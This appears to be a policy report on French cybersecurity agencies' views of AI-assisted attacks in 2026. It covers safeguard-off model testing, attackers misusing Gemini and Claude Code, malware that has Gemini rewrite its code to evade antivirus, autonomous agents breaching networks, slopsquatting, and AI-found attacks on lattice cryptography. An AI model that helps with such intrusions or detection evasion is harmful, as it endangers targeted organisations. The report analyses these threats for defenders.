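Once a company has released a model to the public, ANSSI and INESIA can test it as any customer can, with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to help with an attack, they learn that the safeguard worked that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who got around it. Testing a closed model without its safeguards, or before release, normally requires the developer's cooperation. Securing advanced models is one of INESIA's missions, but that doesn't give it a right of access to them.

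Britain is an example of what such cooperation makes possible. On 1 December 2026, its AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with safeguards off, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Euronews' *Deux modèles d’OpenAI réussissent en 5 h le test de piratage* (2026) gives the time as five hours. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so they might do worse against a well-defended company. A test of the public versions with safeguards on could have missed this ability.

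According to *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got late access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them for cyber risks by 10 September 2026. ENISA's access doesn't automatically extend to ANSSI or INESIA, but France could benefit if ENISA shares its findings.

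Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, presents these tests as the first checks under the EU's AI Act. That may be an overstatement, because the Act makes the European Commission, not ENISA, responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do this. INESIA's members have the right skills, so France could gain access to models through such appointments. This would be less useful before a model's release, because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market.

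The American government may be a bigger obstacle to testing models before release than the companies. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 25 September 2026) reported that Washington was refusing to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation, and that it would itself get first access to new frontier models. If this policy lasts, a developer's consent won't be enough to give French testers access before release, and a larger budget for INESIA wouldn't change that. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download and test them without permission, including with the safeguards removed.

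## How much do ANSSI and its directors think AI helps attackers?

ANSSI and Strubel think AI makes attackers faster and lets them hit more targets, but doesn't give them fundamentally new kinds of attack. This view has proved fairly accurate about techniques but less so about who can carry out an attack, and parts of the agency's February 2026 assessment were out of date within months.

### What ANSSI had seen by February 2026

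ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary dated 4 February, reports no known AI-assisted cyberattack on a French target. ANSSI had not itself identified any AI system that could run every stage of an attack alone. It also knew of no proven case in which attackers had exploited a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw that nobody has yet published or fixed) that a generative model had found.

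The absence of known AI-assisted attacks on French targets is weak evidence that there were none. ANSSI notes that it is hard to judge attackers' progress just by watching how they interact with their targets. Someone who receives a phishing email can't see the chat that may have produced it. ANSSI's investigators had also several times found websites that looked AI-generated and that attackers used to host malware or profile visitors. The agency presumably didn't count these as AI-assisted attacks, or couldn't be sure that AI had made them.

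ANSSI relied heavily on technology companies and security firms for information about activity abroad. Google had reported that at least ten groups linked to Iran, twenty to China, nine to North Korea and three to Russia had used its Gemini model. Attackers were using AI to write phishing messages, invent fake companies and employees, and sort through stolen data. The malware Promptflux contained a function that prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it.

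ANSSI thought AI was much less useful for finding new flaws, which still took human skill. When researchers tested about fifty models, only three produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and only after many hours. But the agency also mentioned signs of progress on the defenders' side, such as XBOW, an AI system that had submitted hundreds of flaw reports to programmes that pay for them.

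For experienced groups, ANSSI compared AI to the generic hacking tools they already use. The agency considered it plausible that these groups would fully or almost fully automate an attack in the short or medium term.

By then something close to this had already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had misused Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft against nearly 30 organisations. Foissey writes in *Agents IA*, a short briefing published by Microsoft, that the AI carried out most of the technical actions itself.

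ANSSI doesn't discuss this campaign in the body of its summary, although it cites another source from as late as 25 November 2025. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since ANSSI wrote about French targets and systems it had identified itself, and "most" of the actions isn't all of them. Still, the campaign was some of the best available evidence on automation. ANSSI may have been wary of an account that only Anthropic could check against its own logs, but it used Google's account of how people misused Gemini, which has the same weakness.

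### The French reaction to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company released it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first.

Poupard took part in the French debate through the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a 17-member council on AI and digital affairs that he co-chairs with Anne Bouverot. That month, the council published a short note, *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The note is a collective text, so it may not reflect Poupard's own view on every point.

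The council called AI's progress in finding flaws unprecedented, but thought it too early to tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It was also suspicious of the publicity, pointing out that calling your own model dangerous is a clever way to advertise it. It noted that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, then released it six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's first test of Mythos found that it could exploit systems with weak security, which the council cited as a reason to get basic security right.

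Its most useful argument is that finding more flaws with AI can hurt organisations that are slow to install patches, the updates that fix flaws, even when defenders are the ones who find them. Software should become safer if suppliers fix the flaws AI finds. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it on any machine that hasn't been updated. Many organisations already can't keep up with patches, and some in industrial computing have no regular patching at all.

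Campus Cyber was more alarmed. Its *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026), published in May, accepts that attacks attributed to AI were still marginal among observed incidents, but calls the change under way a "rupture complète", a complete break. Campus Cyber expected openly available models, perhaps Chinese ones, to have abilities similar to Mythos's by the end of 2026. If that is right, keeping a model like Mythos from the public gives defenders only months of extra time.

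Both bodies complained that France had to rely on American and British accounts of a model it couldn't test. Campus Cyber thought the jump in performance was probably real, because the UK AI Security Institute had confirmed that the model was significantly better at finding and exploiting flaws. But Campus Cyber still wanted an independent European assessment.

### Does AI only speed up existing attacks?

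At his hearing on 13 May, Strubel called AI an acceleration rather than a total break and did not name Mythos, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

He and Campus Cyber disagree less than their wording suggests. Campus Cyber also describes Mythos as continuing a steep trend, and as more a sign of acceleration than a technical break. It uses "complete break" mostly to describe the change for the security industry, which will depend on AI models that other people build.

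Strubel said much the same in October at the Assises, a large security conference in Monaco. He called AI a force multiplier that would not make impossible attacks possible, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in the French publication Next.

Several attacks from the autumn support his view. *Les hackers passent un cap* (Claessens, 2026) reports that criminals were handing parts of their operations to agents that work almost unsupervised, which could make attacks much faster without revolutionising the techniques. *Une IA autonome s’introduit chez des experts en cybersécurité* (Claessens, 2026) describes an agent that attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. The agent chose its own next steps and moved very quickly, but was so clumsy that it sabotaged its own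 attack.

Other attackers have had more success. Both state-linked groups and criminals have adopted Artex, a framework in which AI agents carry out intrusion tests. They use it to map networks, attack passwords and look for flaws, all of which attackers did long before AI. Microsoft's analysts, cited in Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026), say that in some intrusions the attackers had privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Attackers also reportedly used Artex against the European Commission. In *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, Marchive (2026) traces the wave of offensive agentic AI to Asia in September and describes it as still spreading in December, though he doesn't think the situation is hopeless.

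ANSSI's statement that it knew of no system able to run a whole attack alone has held up less well. By the end of October, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boero (2026), in *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier*, writes that after this, the question of whether AI can conduct a cyberattack alone was no longer theoretical.

In the British test of 1 December, two OpenAI models took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network unaided. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get through, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show that the models could take over a well-run bank. But the result is hard to reconcile with ANSSI's February description of most models as too unstable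 and limited to find new flaws quickly.

Whether Strubel is right about "impossible" attacks depends on who the attacker is. A skilled team could probably have broken into the British test network without AI, so in his sense the attack was always possible, but a teenager with $168 could not have done it. Strubel told the committee about lone attackers, some as young as 15, who steal data for money and recognition. If people like that can rent the skills of an experienced team, many attacks become possible for them, even if textbooks already describe every technique.

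More attacks would also be a serious problem even if none were new, because a small agency could run out of people to handle them. Strubel said about 60% of the data thefts attackers claimed in 2025 were bluff, but ANSSI has to check each claim, and disproving a false one takes as much work as analysing a real theft. Attackers could use AI to produce convincing fake samples of stolen data with little effort.

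### Many copies of the same model

Strubel also warned the committee that AI doesn't yet come with the security guarantees of ordinary software, and that spreading the same models widely and quickly could create a monoculture. A flaw in one model would then affect thousands of organisations at once, and might not be discovered until they depend on the model.

He gave no example, but ANSSI's February summary contains a small one. AI coding tools sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Attackers collect these names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for programmers to install the packages. This technique, known as slopsquatting, works best when a model repeats the same mistake for many users, so the more popular the model, the more victims one fake package can reach.

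The obvious remedy is to use several different models, but a ministry that uses five has to test and monitor all five. Strubel supports the Ariane reform partly because shared tools are easier to secure, and the same reasoning applies to AI models. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise on a few models and keep a tested replacement ready for critical work.

### Living with unpatched flaws

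Strubel expects people to identify around 50,000 software flaws in a year. He thinks organisations cannot fix each one instantly, and should build systems that can tolerate an unpatched flaw for a while.

According to the official record, he said that attackers exploit about 30% of these flaws within 24 hours of publication. Taken literally, that would be 15,000 a year. A committee member gave a more plausible version, in which 29% of the flaws *that attackers exploited* in 2025 were attacked on or before the day of publication. The argument still holds with the corrected figure, because even an organisation that installs every patch within the hour will sometimes be too late if the attack comes first.

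Tolerating a flaw means limiting what an intruder can do with it, for instance by dividing the network into separate parts, restricting access rights and keeping backups out of reach. Saillofest (2026), in *L’IA fait changer d’échelle les menaces cyber*, reports that criminals need less than 30 minutes to spread inside a network they have compromised, and that the gap between the publication of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation is nearly 70 times shorter than in 2018. A security team may not read an overnight alert within half an hour, so these barriers have to be in place beforehand and work without anyone stepping in.

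Strubel's advice to tolerate flaws temporarily could also become an excuse for leaving them unfixed for years. The same committee member noted that at the end of 2025, more than 6,200 systems in France still had flaws that had been public since 2023 or 2024.

### The attacks of summer 2026

ANSSI called the summer of 2026, when attackers stole tax data from the French state, "horrible", according to Clapaud (2026) in *UECC 2026*. It is unclear whether the agency attributes any of that summer's attacks to AI.

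In *Assises de la sécurité 2026* (2026), Clapaud concludes from the recent data thefts that organisations need to return to the basics. This fits what Strubel said in May about earlier thefts, which mostly exploited elementary weaknesses that attackers have used for years. But this doesn't rule out the use of AI, because an attacker with an AI agent would also try the easy ways in first. Fixing the basics will make organisations safer from attackers with or without AI.

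### AI and encryption

Breaking encryption is the clearest example of an impossible attack that AI could make possible. Speed alone isn't enough to break good encryption, because doing so would take more computing than anyone could ever have, but a mathematical discovery could change that. In its notice of 4 December 2026, ANSSI considers it probable that some of today's encryption methods will weaken, whether through quantum computers, better AI models, academic research or all three. ANSSI expresses more worry there than Strubel did in his remark at the Assises.

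The notice responds to several recent results, especially four papers by Anthropic on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the owner of a secret key can find the grid point nearest to a given position, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently without the key. Much of post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, relies on this difficulty.

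The American standards institute NIST uses structured lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern, in its standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA and FN-DSA (for digital signatures). The structure makes the methods more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit. FrodoKEM, another standard, uses lattices without this structure.

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found an attack on structured lattices. Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November, about two weeks before publication. ANSSI largely shares the technical conclusions of their analysis, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

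The attack needs a large quantum computer. Its novelty is how slowly the amount of computation grows with *n*, the size of each structured block in the lattice. For a fixed number of blocks, *k*, the amount is roughly *n* raised to a power that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. This is called quasi-polynomial growth, and it is far slower than exponential growth. In a simplified example, when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2 to the power *n* rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while *n* to the power log₂ *n* rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

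The real attack has much larger exponents than these simplified figures. Against NIST's standards, it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ANSSI compares this with an estimated 2²⁵⁶ electrons in the universe. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations but are also infeasible.

The slow growth also helps an attacker less than it might seem, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising *k*, which makes this attack harder. This is another reason to follow ANSSI's advice to choose the highest security level possible.

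Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic's other findings strengthen confidence in lattices without special structure. But the review group expects someone to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. The group also mentions separate, non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

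Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a similar result from earlier in the year. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to improve an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and had told HAWK's designers in June.

ANSSI tells organisations to hurry towards lattice-based methods, even though AI has just begun to weaken them, because it considers staying with older methods worse. A quantum computer could break widely used older methods such as RSA with far fewer resources than the new attack on lattices requires. Somebody can also record encrypted messages today and wait for a machine that can decrypt them.

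ANSSI recommends hybrid encryption, which combines a well-tested older method with a post-quantum one, such as lattice-based encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. The data stays protected if only one method fails, whether because a quantum computer breaks the older one or because a mathematician or an AI model finds a way to break the lattice-based one on an ordinary computer.

Someone with both a powerful quantum computer and a greatly improved version of Anthropic's attack could still break both layers. ANSSI therefore also wants standards based on a variety of mathematical problems, and products that let their owners replace the encryption. The review group goes a little further and urges standards bodies to make more alternatives a priority, even if they are less efficient.

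The timetable has not changed. ANSSI wants organisations to move all their sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and to deploy no new system or product without it after that. Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026) also highlights the 2030 date. This is a recommendation, but ANSSI has some leverage over suppliers because it will require protection against quantum computers for its security qualification, from 2027 for the most critical products and from 2028 for the rest.
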